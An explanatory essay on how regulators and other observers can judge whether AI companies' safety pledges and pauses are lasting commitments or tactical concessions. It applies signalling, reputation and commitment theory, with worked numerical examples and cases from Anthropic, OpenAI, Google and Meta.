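# How to tell lasting safety commitments from tactical concessions by AI companies

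## What an observer has to work out

Governments, employees, customers and protesters put pressure on the companies that build the most capable AI systems over safety, and the companies often respond with concessions, which are restraints, reforms or promises made while the pressure lasts. Some concessions turn out to be durable commitments, which the company keeps after the pressure has gone, even when doing so puts it at a disadvantage. Others are tactical concessions, which the company makes to relieve the pressure and expects to withdraw or weaken when it can. The two can look the same when they are announced, so regulators, job candidates and rival companies have to decide how far to rely on a concession before they know which kind it is.

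On 30 November 2026, for example, Anthropic announced that it would start training its next model at least six weeks late. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company wanted the time to improve the model's safety and to protect its weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, from theft. The company said that no incident had prompted the delay and that it might extend the delay in January. Its shares, newly listed that month, rose about 7%. But *Same Song, New Ticker*, a commentary on techtrenches.dev, points out that nobody outside the company had seen the original date, nobody outside will see training begin, and Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough. The announcement is consistent with a firm that will hold back when it matters, but also with one that gained some goodwill while giving up little, or one that was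 running late anyway.

### What AI companies concede

The voluntary pledge is the loosest form of concession. In September 2026, six companies joined President Trump in signing a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). An earlier pledge was more specific. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish a frontier safety framework, a policy on how a company tests its strongest models for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. Four more companies joined later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that had published a framework by December 2025. It was published by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models and introduced the idea of such policies in 2023. METR's index of the documents, *Frontier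 AI Safety Policies*, listed six signatories that had yet to publish a framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

Most frameworks set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk without new safeguards. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry, for instance, if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. Companies use thresholds to make if-then commitments, promising to add certain safeguards before release, or to stop, if a model reaches the threshold. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve policies and conditions for halting development in eight. All twelve had provisions for updating the policy, so every company has kept the right to change its commitments.

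A pause is a temporary halt to training, internal use or release. Its length matters less than its exit condition (the test that must be met before the company lifts the pause) and who applies that test. Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that, besides delaying the start of training, Anthropic had put the general release of new frontier models on hold until it improved its misuse classifiers (filters that catch dangerous requests). In both cases, Anthropic itself judges whether the condition has been met.

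### Three questions

Commentary on concessions tends to run together additionality, intent and survival.

Additionality is the part of a firm's conduct that would not have happened without the pledge. Nobody observes what a firm would have done without pledging, so researchers who study environmental agreements estimate it from similar firms that made no pledge. If a chemical company cuts its emissions by 10% after signing an agreement, and comparable companies that did not sign cut theirs by 8%, the agreement seems to account for two percentage points. It may account for less, because firms choose whether to sign. The environmental policy brief *Voluntary Approaches* notes that firms generally stay out when improvement would cost them more than it brings. The firms that sign therefore tend to have their own reasons to improve. The OECD's *Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Policy* (2003)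 concluded that the environmental effectiveness of such schemes is "often questionable". By the same reasoning, an AI company that postpones a training run has made no concession if late chips would have delayed the run anyway.

Intent is whether the firm means to keep the change. People within a firm may differ on this. The chief executive may believe in a pause while the head of product is waiting for it to end, and what matters is the intention of whoever could end it. Outsiders can mistake a tactical concession for a lasting commitment, or a lasting commitment for a tactical concession. *The Credible Executive* (Posner and Vermeule, 2006) describes a political version of the second, less familiar error: without a credible signal of good motives, voters cannot tell good presidents from bad, so they withhold discretion that they would have preferred to grant. Similarly, a regulator who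 treats every concession as insincere gives sincere companies little reason to make one.

Survival is whether the change would outlast the company's present leaders and incentives. *Institutional commitments and democracy* (Sánchez-Cuenca, 1997) takes from the political scientist Terry Moe two problems that face any governing party. It can go back on its own deal, and it cannot stop the next government from undoing the deal. Companies have both problems. A chief executive who made a commitment sincerely can lose the job, or can keep it and answer to different owners. After Anthropic's stock-market debut, Scripps News described a company under pressure to maintain its safety values while managing Wall Street's expectations. A statement of intent made before the listing could not have fully accounted for that pressure.

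Whether a concession changes what a company does and whether it will last are separate questions. A company may stop work for six weeks with no intention of ever doing so again. Another may sincerely announce a testing rule that its engineers have followed for years, in which case the rule will probably last, but the announcement adds nothing to what the company already does.

### Intent and constraint

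Whether a firm wants to keep a promise is a separate question from whether it could break it. Sánchez-Cuenca identifies two ways of binding oneself: removing an option, or attaching a penalty to it. His example of a penalty is a dieter who authorises his boss to dock his pay by 5% for every kilo he gains. Such arrangements are called commitment devices.

Take four invented companies. Each promises that it will not train its next model until an outside firm has audited its security.

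| | Bound | Not bound |
|---|---|---|
| **Sincere** | The founders want the audit. They sign a contract that lets their cloud provider switch off the computers if training starts without it. | The founders want the audit. They post the promise on the company's website. |
| **Insincere** | The executives want to get through a Senate hearing and would like to drop the audit by spring, but a lender has made it a condition of a large loan. | The executives want to get through a Senate hearing. They post the promise on the company's website and plan to edit the page in spring. |

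For some months all four behave identically. Then a rival releases a stronger model while the auditors are behind schedule. The executives whose commitment is only on a web page edit the page. The executives with the loan object, look for another lender, and comply unless they find one. The founders with a web page keep their commitment until their board replaces them. The founders with the cloud contract hold out longest, because the company could reverse course only if they changed their minds or were replaced, and it also found a way out of the contract.

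A firm's sincerity therefore doesn't determine whether its commitment will last, since good binding can hold a reluctant firm and a sincere one can still fail. Sánchez-Cuenca goes further and denies that a plan everyone already wants to follow is a commitment, because there is no temptation to bind against. He rejects the category of "motivational commitments" proposed by Kenneth Shepsle, another political scientist. That seems too strict for an outsider's purposes, because restraint out of conviction protects the public as well as any other kind while it lasts. But a conviction can change without anyone outside the firm noticing.

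### Why waiting does not settle it

Waiting to see what the company does helps, but less than one might expect, because an observer cannot tell from a reversal or a long record of compliance alone why the company acted as it did.

In 2018, after employees protested against its involvement in Project Maven, a Pentagon programme, Google announced that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance. In 2025 it removed the commitment, citing competition and a complex geopolitical landscape. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* treats this as part of a pattern in which companies make bold promises under scrutiny and retract them later. It also allows that this shift may have been merited, in which case the flexibility of a voluntary pledge worked as intended. The reversal alone fits either reading. It would help to know whether Google had said beforehand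 what would change its mind. A company that has learned something can usually say what it learned, and "competition" is a weak explanation, though not an absurd one.

The number of revisions is also little help in judging a company's commitment. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's frontier safety framework, from September 2023 onwards. Five belong to the 3.x series that began in February 2026. These revisions may have weakened the policy or fixed problems in it, so an observer has to read what changed.

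The opposite mistake is to trust a promise because it is old. Meta promised in its framework to stop development if a model reached its critical risk threshold and the company could not mitigate the risk. Until a model reaches that threshold, the promise requires nothing of Meta, so years of keeping it don't show whether the company would stop. A company can also leave a promise in place while its practice moves away from it, a gap known as decoupling. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with access close to that of an employee. Within months Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, judged that the companies were letting evaluators in but not giving them the full access they had promised.

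### How much an act should move an observer

Bayes' rule gives a way to do the weighing. For this purpose it is enough to sort firms into two types, durable and tactical, and to write the observer's belief as odds:

odds that the firm is durable, after the act = odds before the act × (chance that a durable firm would do it ÷ chance that a tactical firm would do it)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Suppose an observer starts with a 40% belief that a firm is durable, which makes the odds 40 to 60, or 0.67. The firm then signs a pledge that 80% of durable firms and 60% of tactical firms would sign. The ratio is 80 ÷ 60, or 1.33, so the odds become 0.89 and the probability rises seven points to about 47%. If the firm had instead done something that 50% of durable firms and 5% of tactical firms would do, the ratio would be 10, the odds would become 6.7, and the probability would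 rise to about 87%. This second action is far better evidence than the pledge, even though fewer durable firms would take it, because very few tactical firms would.

The weak pledge is useful mainly when a company refuses to sign it. 20% of durable firms and 40% of tactical firms refuse, so a refusal halves the odds that a firm is durable and lowers the observer's estimate from 40% to 25%. Refusing shifts the estimate about twice as much as signing does. A company also can't easily make up for weak pledges by signing many of them. Three signings, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.33, would raise the estimate from 40% to 61% if they were independent, but a firm that finds one pledge easy to sign will find the next one easy too.

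Years of compliance are weak evidence of a lasting commitment if nothing tempted the company to break it. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 40% chance that a company's commitment is lasting. If every company with a lasting commitment and 95% of those with a tactical one would keep a promise through a year without temptation, five such years raise the estimate to only 46%. If 90% of companies with lasting commitments and 30% of those with tactical ones would keep it through a hard year, a single hard year raises the estimate from 40% to 67%.

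These percentages are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for AI companies. The rule is useful mainly because it shows where people disagree. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that six weeks is substantial when only a few months often separate the leading American companies. The commentator at techtrenches.dev replied, in effect, that the stock market had not treated it as a cost. They disagree about the bottom of the fraction, which is how likely a tactical firm would have been to do the same. An act is a costly signal if such a firm would find it too expensive to copy.

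Legal requirements also change the ratio. If a law requires the security audit, durable and tactical firms will both commission one, so the ratio falls to nearly 1 and the observer learns almost nothing about which kind of firm they are watching. Cowen, Glazer and Zajc (2000) similarly argued that discretion in public policy reveals information about the people who exercise it, and so can make policy more predictable in the long run. A regulator who requires the audit gets it, but loses some of the evidence about how the company would behave where the law does not apply.

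## Signalling theory: what a concession reveals about intent

An observer can learn as little about a company's intent from a voluntary concession as from a legally required one, if every company would find the concession worth making. Economists developed signalling theory to work out which actions are informative. Their original case was an employer choosing among job applicants without being able to see how good they are.

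### Who could afford to copy it

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) describes an employer hiring from two groups of applicants: the less able, who would each produce output worth 1, and the abler, who would each produce output worth 2. The employer cannot tell them apart before hiring, but it can see their education. In this model, education doesn't make anyone more productive. Reaching education level y costs the less able applicants y in money and effort, and the abler ones y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone who has reached a required level, y*, and 1 to everyone else.

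A less able applicant gets 1 without the education and 2 − y* with it, so they will skip it if y* is above 1. A more able applicant gets 2 − y*/2 with it, which is more than 1 if y* is below 2. Any requirement y* between 1 and 2 sorts the applicants perfectly, even though the education teaches them nothing useful.

The same reasoning applies to a company's concession. It separates durable firms from tactical ones if

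cost to a durable firm < gain from being believed < cost to a tactical firm

Suppose any AI company gains 4 units of benefit, through easier recruitment and gentler regulation, if people believe its safety commitment will last. A company delays its next model, and any company would lose 3 units from a delay of that length. Companies with lasting commitments and companies making tactical concessions would both gain 1 unit overall, so both delay, and an observer can't use the delay to tell them apart.

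Instead of a delay, the company could sign a contract to pay 10 if it breaks its promise. A durable firm thinks it has a 10% chance of breaking the promise, so signing costs it 1 on average. A tactical firm puts its chance at 70%, so signing costs it 7. Only the durable firm signs. Any penalty between about 5.7 and 40 would have the same effect. Both firms would sign if the penalty were smaller, and neither would if it were larger.

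The contract costs the durable firm a third as much as the delay, but it is much better evidence of intent. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more the sacrifice would have cost a company that didn't mean it, which people often overlook when they argue over whether a sacrifice was "real".

A delay can still separate firms if some gain more than others from being believed. The example assumed that they all gain equally, which may be false. A tactical firm may expect observers to discover its intent within a year, or may care less about recruits who want to work on safety. If being believed is worth 4 to a durable firm but only 2 to a tactical one, the example's delay, which loses each firm 3, is worthwhile only for the durable firm. OpenAI's pause in the summer of 2026 is evidence of intent only if firms differ in some such way. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board,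 called that pause a positive sign, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

The contract's penalty can also change what a firm does, which complicates what signing reveals about intent. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, observes that scholars of international relations had often confused commitment with signalling, and the arithmetic shows why that is easy to do. The tactical firm's expected cost of 7 assumed that it would give in to temptation and pay the 10. If the temptation turns out to be worth only 5, the firm will keep its promise instead. Signing then carries a 70% chance of forgoing 5, an expected cost of 3.5, which is less than the 4 it gains. The tactical firm therefore signs and keeps its word, just as the durable firm does. An observer learns nothing about the firm's intent, even though the promise is kept.

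Spence's model also shows that signalling can be wasteful. If half the applicants are able and nobody can signal, the employer pays everyone the average, 1.5. Once education becomes the test, the able applicants spend more than 0.5 on it to earn 2, so they are left with less than 1.5, and the less able earn only 1. A sincere company may likewise decide that proving its sincerity isn't worth the expense, so refusing to make a costly gesture is weaker evidence of bad faith than it looks.

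In Spence's job-market model, employers hire successive groups of applicants, see how they perform, and correct their beliefs about what education indicates. Observers of AI companies have less evidence to learn from, because only a handful of companies build frontier models and few of their promises have been seriously tested. An observer with a bad rule for judging which concessions are sincere may therefore keep using it for years.

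### What words alone can tell

Most concessions start as statements, and many go no further. Game theorists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it or going back on it. *Lecture 4* of an MIT course on game theory (Wolitzky, 2024) shows that any such exchange has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the listener ignores the speaker and the speaker has no reason to say anything meaningful. Babbling is the only possible outcome when the speaker wants the same yes-or-no response whatever the truth is. A company that wants outsiders to believe in its commitment to safety is in this position. It wants to be believed whether the commitment is lasting or tactical, so it will say that it takes safety seriously in either case.

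Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, argue that costless statements can be informative but do not generally lead to efficient outcomes. The standard model of such statements comes from Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*. In their model, the speaker knows something that the listener does not, and the two want similar but not identical things. The speaker gives a vague report, naming only the range in which the truth lies. The report can be more informative when the two sides' preferences are closer.

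In an example adapted from Wolitzky, a regulator is deciding how much freedom to give a company, on a scale from 0 to 100. The right amount is 0, 25, 50 or 75, all equally likely, and only the company knows which. The company always wants 19 points more than the right amount. The regulator can't believe exact reports, because if it did, a company whose right amount was 0 would claim 25, which is only 6 points more than it wants, whereas the truth would leave it 19 points short.

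The regulator can believe a cruder report. Suppose the company can say only "we should have no freedom" or "we should have some", and the regulator responds to the first with 0 and to the second with 50, the average of the other three amounts. A company that should have no freedom wants 19, which is closer to 0 than to 50, so it admits the truth. Companies that should have some freedom all do better with 50 than with 0, so none of them would make that admission falsely.

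Among AI companies' statements, admissions against interest deserve the most attention. A company that says its safeguards failed is more believable than one that says they worked. The exception is an admission that also serves as advertising. A company that says "Our model is too dangerous to release" may be telling the truth, but it is also telling investors that the model is powerful.

Comparisons can also be informative. Wolitzky describes a model by Archishman Chakraborty and Rick Harbaugh in which a seller has two goods and a buyer will take at most one. The seller wants a sale and doesn't mind which good it sells, so it has no reason to lie about which is better. Telling the buyer which is better raises the chance of a sale from a half to two-thirds. A company that tells a regulator its protections against biological misuse are weaker than its protections against hacking may be believable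 for the same reason. Wolitzky doubts the result is robust, since even a slight preference for selling one of the goods could determine what the seller says. Likewise, a company that would rather have inspectors look at biology than at hacking could say its biological protections are weaker whether or not they are.

Breaking almost any real promise has some consequence for the company. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk at one end of a continuum and statements that the speaker can withhold but not falsify at the other. A promise to "be transparent about testing" is close to cheap talk. "We will publish the auditor's full report by 1 March" is just as easy to say, but anyone can check on 2 March whether the company did it. A company making a tactical concession has more to fear from the dated promise, so making that promise is better evidence of a lasting commitment.

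### Four kinds of cost

The theory of what makes a signal costly owes much to the study of war. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguished two ways for a state's leaders to show that they mean what they say. They can sink costs by doing something that is immediately expensive, such as mobilising troops. Or they can tie their hands by making a public threat, so that their own citizens will punish them if they back down.

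Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that sunk costs and tied hands differ in two ways. A state pays a sunk cost at the start, whatever happens later, but pays for tied hands afterwards and only if it goes back on its word. Combining timing and conditionality differently gives two more kinds of signal. Instalment costs fall due later, whatever the state does. Reducible costs fall due at the start, but the state recovers part of them by following through. Quek compares reducible costs to threatening to move out after a quarrel when one's bags are already packed.

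*Decoding Intentions* brought Quek's four mechanisms into AI policy and gives examples of each. Toner co-wrote the report, which was published by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University.

| Kind of cost | When the company pays | Effect of keeping the promise | CSET's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | At the start | None | Large investments in facilities for testing AI systems |
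| Reducible | At the start | The company recovers some of the cost | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret |
| Instalment | Later | None | Tools that keep account of how data centres use AI chips |
| Tied hands | Later | The company pays nothing | A public commitment to test and evaluate models |

CSET defines costly signals as statements or actions that leave the sender worse off if it backs down. This definition fits tied hands but not sunk costs, which a company incurs whether it backs down or not. The difference matters because some of the four kinds of cost are much better than others at distinguishing companies with lasting commitments from those making tactical concessions.

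A sunk cost has the same weakness as the delay in the earlier example. If a company spends 3 on a testing laboratory, the money is gone whether or not the company later acts on the results. The spending distinguishes firms with lasting commitments only if those firms gain more than others from being believed, or get some other benefit from the laboratory.

Tied hands can separate firms that intend to keep a commitment from those that don't, even when both gain equally, as the contract did, but only if the penalty is real. CSET counts public commitments as tied hands. Whether they qualify depends on who would punish a breach. A president who backs down from a threat can be punished by voters who saw him make it, but when a company quietly edits a policy document, the only people who notice may be the few dozen who read such documents. If the policy has an escape clause, even they may have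 no grounds to complain.

Reducible costs also separate durable firms from tactical ones. Suppose a company spends 6 on specially secured servers and gets 5 back if it keeps its promise to protect its models, because it would then have needed the servers anyway. The durable firm has a 90% chance of keeping the promise, so it expects to lose 1.5. The tactical firm has a 30% chance, so it expects to lose 4.5. If being believed is worth 4, only the durable firm buys the servers. Outsiders tend to discount such spending because the company "would have needed it anyway". That is a sound objection to counting the spending as additional, but the purchase is still evidence of intent because the servers are worth more to a company that plans to follow through.

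Instalments are harder to interpret than CSET's list suggests. Quek distinguishes instalments that the sender must keep paying from those it can stop paying, and points out that the second kind needs tied hands to support it. An AI company that hires a permanent team of outside testers can usually dismiss them, and this can reverse Spence's condition. Suppose the testers cost 0.6 a year for five years. A durable firm expects to pay 3, while a tactical firm that plans to dismiss them after one year expects to pay only 0.6, so the signal is cheaper for the tactical firm. The remedy is for observers to grant a year's worth of trust for each year of payment, and to withdraw it when the payments stop.

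The CSET report's main example of instalment costs is Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot Claude until another company had released something similar, giving up possible revenue in the meantime. According to the report, this made Anthropic's commitment to safety more credible. It probably did for anyone who thought a less scrupulous company would have seized the lead. But Anthropic could have stopped the losses at any time by releasing Claude, and a company whose product was not ready would have lost the same revenue. Because the delay was tied to a rival's release, it showed how Anthropic behaved when it could have been first to market, but was weaker evidence of how it would behave once it was behind.

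Real concessions often combine sunk costs with tied hands, which can make them harder to interpret than concessions that involve only one. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, argues that mobilising an army does both at once, because it is costly and also makes the mobilised side more likely to win. Bluffing is possible in his model, but not in models with only one kind of cost. Similarly, an AI company that stops work to rebuild its security loses time but gains a stronger product to sell to cautious customers. An observer who considers only the lost time will overrate the pause as a signal.

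### What a clean record is worth

Spence chose job applicants as his example because they enter the market too rarely to build a reputation, so employers have to rely on costly signals instead. AI companies deal with the same regulators, customers and recruits year after year, which gives them good reason to build a reputation. Companies making tactical concessions have this incentive too, so it is hard for an observer to tell them from companies making lasting commitments.

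Two 1982 papers, one by David Kreps and Robert Wilson and the other by Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, explained why a firm might accept short-term losses to build a reputation. Their example was a chain store that faces a series of would-be competitors in different towns. A price war costs the store more than sharing a market would. But if competitors think there is even a small chance that the store prefers price wars, a store without that preference still profits from fighting the first competitors, because doing so deters the rest. It stops fighting as the last towns approach, because it has fewer markets left to protect.

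A tactical AI company is in the same position as the ordinary store. Suppose there are 100 companies, 40 durable and 60 tactical. Each makes a small promise this year and would gain 2 by breaking it. Next year a regulator decides which companies to exempt from binding rules, and it is willing to exempt a company only if that company is at least 50% likely to be durable. A tactical company that is exempted will break a much larger promise and gain 20.

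In equilibrium, 20 of the 60 tactical companies break the small promise and 40 keep it, so 80 companies have clean records and half of those are durable. At those odds the regulator is indifferent about whether to leave a company with a clean record free, and it does so for one in ten. A tactical company that keeps the promise therefore has a 10% chance of gaining 20, which is worth 2, the same as it would get immediately by breaking the promise. If all 60 kept the promise, the regulator would see only a 40% chance that any given company was durable and would leave none of them free, so the tactical companies would have no reason to keep it. They would not all break it either, because a clean record would then prove that a company was durable, and any tactical company could gain 20 by keeping the promise.

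In this example, a clean record raises the probability that a company is durable from 40% to 50%, but half the companies with a perfect history will still break the promise that matters if they get the chance. If 60 of the companies had been durable at the outset, the regulator would have been willing to leave them all free. Every tactical company would then have kept the small promise, and a clean record would not have changed the probability that a company was durable.

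An early promise that was harder to keep would have helped. If breaking it had been worth 25, more than the 20 at stake later, every tactical company would have broken it at once. Here too, an observer learns more from one promise that was hard to keep than from many easy ones. Broken promises are more informative than kept ones in this model, where all 20 companies that broke the small promise were tactical. Real companies also break promises through incompetence or because circumstances changed, so inferring tactical intent from a broken promise is less certain.

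These signalling models give particular reason to discount an AI company's early record, because the stakes rise as the technology improves. When the company's AI systems were weak and its revenue small, it had relatively little to gain by breaking its word. This reasoning applies only if the company foresaw the larger temptation. A company that behaved well in 2023 without imagining what its systems would be worth in 2026 was not building a reputation to exploit later, and its record deserves more credit.

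### Restraint under threat of regulation

A company may make a concession simply because a government would otherwise force it to, rather than to make its promises believable. Amihai Glazer and Henry McMillan (1992) described a monopolist that keeps prices below the most profitable level so that legislators won't intervene. Kathleen Segerson and Thomas Miceli (1998) applied similar reasoning to polluters who agree to cut emissions under the threat of legislation. In a model by John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett (2000), the threat comes from citizens, who would have to spend money and effort to organise and lobby. Firms clean up just enough that citizens don't find this worthwhile.

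In its simplest form, a firm restrains itself as long as

chance of regulation × cost of regulation > cost of restraint

If regulation would cost a company 50 and has a 20% chance of happening, a restraint that removes the threat has an expected saving of 10. If the restraint costs 6, the company will adopt it regardless of its views on safety. The expected saving exceeds the cost only while the chance of regulation is above 12%. If the chance falls to 10%, the expected saving is 5, and a company with no other reason for restraint will drop it.

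Restraint usually reduces the threat of regulation without removing it, which gives companies less reason to hold back. Suppose regulation would cost a company 50 and restraint costs 6. Removing a 20% chance of regulation would save the company 10 on average, so restraint would be worth it, but cutting the chance to 10% saves only 5, so the company will not do it. The threat also tends to apply to a whole industry. A company that restrains itself bears all the cost and shares the benefit with its rivals, so each would prefer the others to do it.

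While the threat of regulation or bad publicity is strong, companies with lasting commitments and companies making tactical concessions behave alike, so their restraint is no more evidence of intent than a legally required audit is. Their behaviour differs once the threat weakens. The most useful time to watch a company is therefore after a bill has died, a hostile legislator has lost an election or press coverage has faded. In the early 1990s, for example, American drug companies pledged to limit price rises while Congress debated health reform, and the threat to them weakened when the reform failed.

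The test works only if the threat faded for reasons outside the company's control. In the model by Maxwell and his colleagues, firms are behaving well, so citizens don't organise, but they would start if the firms stopped. A quiet legislature may therefore mean that the threat is still working, in which case a tactical company will keep behaving well and an observer will mistake its commitment for a lasting one. The test is more reliable when the threat fades because an election was decided on other issues than when interest in AI gradually declines.

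The cost of restraint can change at the same time as the threat of regulation. A company that drops a testing rule in the month a rival overtakes it may be responding to the rival, and a company that keeps the rule may be doing so because testing has become cheap. Restraint can also erode gradually, without an announcement. Glazer and McMillan's monopolist can choose any price, so it raises the price a little each time the threat weakens a little. An AI company would do the equivalent by decoupling its practice from its policy, running shorter tests and granting more exemptions while the policy's text stays the same.

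Companies also differ in how much they value the restraint for its own sake. One that sees a benefit of 4 in it bears a net cost of 2, and will keep the restraint until the chance of regulation drops below 4%. It would pass a test conducted at 10% but still give up the restraint once the threat disappeared. A tactical company that knows regulators are watching for a reversal may also wait a while before making one, for the same reason that it keeps small promises. The longer the restraint lasts after the threat has gone, and the more it costs, the less plausible it is that the company is only waiting.

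### When observers misread the signal

All of this assumes that observers can tell how much a sender gives up by acting and draw the right conclusion. The political scientist Robert Jervis gave reason to doubt this. He argued that people tend to fit new evidence to what they already believe about the sender, so the same conciliatory gesture looks like a trick from a rival but sincere from an ally. In a passage that Quek quotes, he was also puzzled that states rely so much on signals that prove so little. He thought President Kennedy's moves in the Berlin crisis of 1961, for example, required little sacrifice and had little military use.

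The experimental evidence partly supports Jervis. In an earlier experiment by Quek, participants he had assigned high resolve were more likely to sink costs, so the signal was informative, but participants who received it were no more likely to give way than those who did not. In the later study, Quek asked 1,707 American adults about an imaginary country that threatened war over territory. He varied the kind of cost attached to the threat and the size of that cost on a scale from 0 to 10, and respondents rated from 0 to 6 how likely the country was to carry out the threat.

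| Kind of cost | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

Large sunk costs and tightly tied hands made the threat more credible, as the theory predicts, but small sunk costs and loosely tied hands did not. Only reducible costs made it more credible whether they were small or large. Instalment costs, even at their largest, made no statistically significant difference compared with no cost. Quek suggests that people discount future costs.

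The left-hand column gives the most reason to worry that observers won't reason as the theory says they should. Every threat in it has a cost of 0, so the threats are equivalent, yet their average ratings ranged from 3.11 to 4.45 depending on how Quek described the missing cost. That gap is nearly three times the effect of raising the tied-hands penalty from nothing to its maximum. The participants were members of the public judging a threat described in a few sentences, and a regulator with months to study a company's promise should do better. But Quek told participants exactly what the signal cost, and nobody tells a regulator what a six-week delay costs an AI company.

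CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that companies may think about costs differently from governments, and that not all signals are intentional. One signal can also obscure another. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it published a "system card", a long account of the model's risks and what the company had done about them. *Decoding Intentions* judges that the system card did less than it might have to convey the company's commitment to safety, partly because the release of ChatGPT a few months earlier had set off a race among OpenAI's competitors.

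Misreading weakens a signal but doesn't make it worthless. Suppose that, one time in five, an observer mistakes the binding contract that only durable firms sign for an empty statement, or the reverse. The observer then sees a binding contract from 80% of durable firms and 20% of tactical ones. This likelihood ratio of 4 raises the estimated probability that a firm is durable from 40% to 73%.

The larger harm may be to the companies' incentives. If half the audience will ignore a costly act, the gain from being believed falls from 4 to 2. A durable firm will no longer accept a delay that costs it 3, and observers who see no delays will conclude that no firms are durable. A durable firm will still accept the contract, which costs it only 1. So a sincere company with a sceptical or inattentive audience should prefer penalties it does not expect to pay over sacrifices it must make up front.

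Observers can also look for evidence that a company cannot easily manipulate, which Jervis called indices to distinguish it from signals. Companies have some control over most facts about themselves, but some facts are slow to change, such as how much revenue comes from the product that a promise would restrain, or how much debt falls due next year. These facts help an observer estimate how strong the temptation to break the promise will be, though they do not show what the executives intend. Every calculation above depends on an estimate of that temptation.

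## Commitment theory: what makes a concession last whatever the intent

A company that makes a commitment sincerely can still give in to the temptation to break it. Economists and political scientists have studied how people bind themselves against temptations they foresee. Sociologists and human rights scholars have studied how a promise made to quiet critics can come to bind someone who never meant to keep it.

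### Why a sincere promise can fail

Suppose a state government is deciding whether to let an AI company build a data centre that would be worth 20 to the company. The state will approve it only if it expects the company to stop training when a model reaches a dangerous threshold. The company would lose 12 by stopping, so keeping the bargain would still leave it 8 better off than without the data centre. Its executives therefore sincerely promise to stop.

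Two years later the data centre is running and a model reaches the threshold. The company would still lose 12 by stopping, but it would gain nothing in return because it already has its data centre. The executives would now do better to continue, even though their values haven't changed and nothing unexpected has happened. A state that foresees this will refuse permission for the data centre, and the company will lose the 8 it could have gained.

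Economists call this problem time inconsistency. The best plan at the outset is no longer the best thing to do when the time comes to carry it out. In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed that the problem can arise even when a government has fixed aims and understands the effects of its policies. In one of their examples, a government would prefer that nobody built on a flood plain, and it could announce that it will never pay for flood defences there. But people know that the government will think houses worth protecting once they are built, so they build anyway, and army engineers then build dams to protect them.

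Kydland and Prescott stress that the problem arises even though the government in their model considers the whole future each time it decides. It arises because the government has no way to make its later self take account of how people act earlier, based on their guesses about what it will do.

An observer should therefore ask what the company will still gain by stopping once a model reaches the threshold. For instance, if the state had to renew the data centre's permit every year, the company could lose the permit by continuing.

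### Giving up the option

One remedy is to remove the choice beforehand. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagines a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying $20,000 would then cost him $25,000 in all, so his refusal to go higher is no longer a bluff.

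Schelling also saw that the device could fail, because the seller could find the third party and offer a small sum to release the buyer from the bet. The contract binds the buyer only if the third party is hard to reach or has no reason to give way. A cloud provider that has agreed to cut off a company's computers would be a poor third party, because it earns money from the training run it is supposed to stop. Schelling suggested betting with many people, since negotiating with all of them would be expensive, or using an institution whose business depends on never renegotiating.

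The other classic remedy is to hand over something valuable as a hostage. Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, studied how firms use hostages to support trade, and linked such commitments to investments that are specialised and hard to reverse. Raub (2009), in *Commitments by Hostage Posting*, states the condition for a hostage to work in its simplest form:

value of the hostage to the giver > what the giver would gain by breaking trust

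The AI company in the example would gain 12 by breaking its promise, so a bond of 15 would be enough to make it keep the promise. A hostage can also work without a contract. Raub describes an employer who fears that a newly trained employee will leave for a better offer. The employee can agree to repay part of the training cost, or can buy a house near the job, which makes leaving more expensive. An AI company does something similar if it builds its business around hospitals and banks that buy only from suppliers with an independent safety certificate. It would then lose those customers if it dropped the safety tests.

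In Raub's simple model, a company would be willing to post a bond of any size because it would never expect to lose it. A real company might break its promise by accident, so even a sincere one may refuse to post a very large bond.

A hostage also fails if the giver values it less than people think, or if the holder is unwilling to carry out the threat. Friedman's *The Hostage Problem* uses the medieval story of William Marshal, whose father gave him to King Stephen of England as a pledge of good behaviour. The father broke his word, reportedly boasting that he could make better sons, and the king could not bring himself to hang the boy. A government that would lose jobs and taxes by closing a data centre would also find it hard to carry out its threat.

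### What binding costs

A company that binds itself completely will keep its promise even when doing so has become foolish. Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, examined the same problem in central banking. A country can hold inflation down by appointing a central banker who cares more about inflation than the public does, but that banker will do too little to protect jobs when a large shock hits the economy. Rogoff found that the ideal appointee puts a large but finite weight on inflation, so partial commitment is better than none or total commitment.

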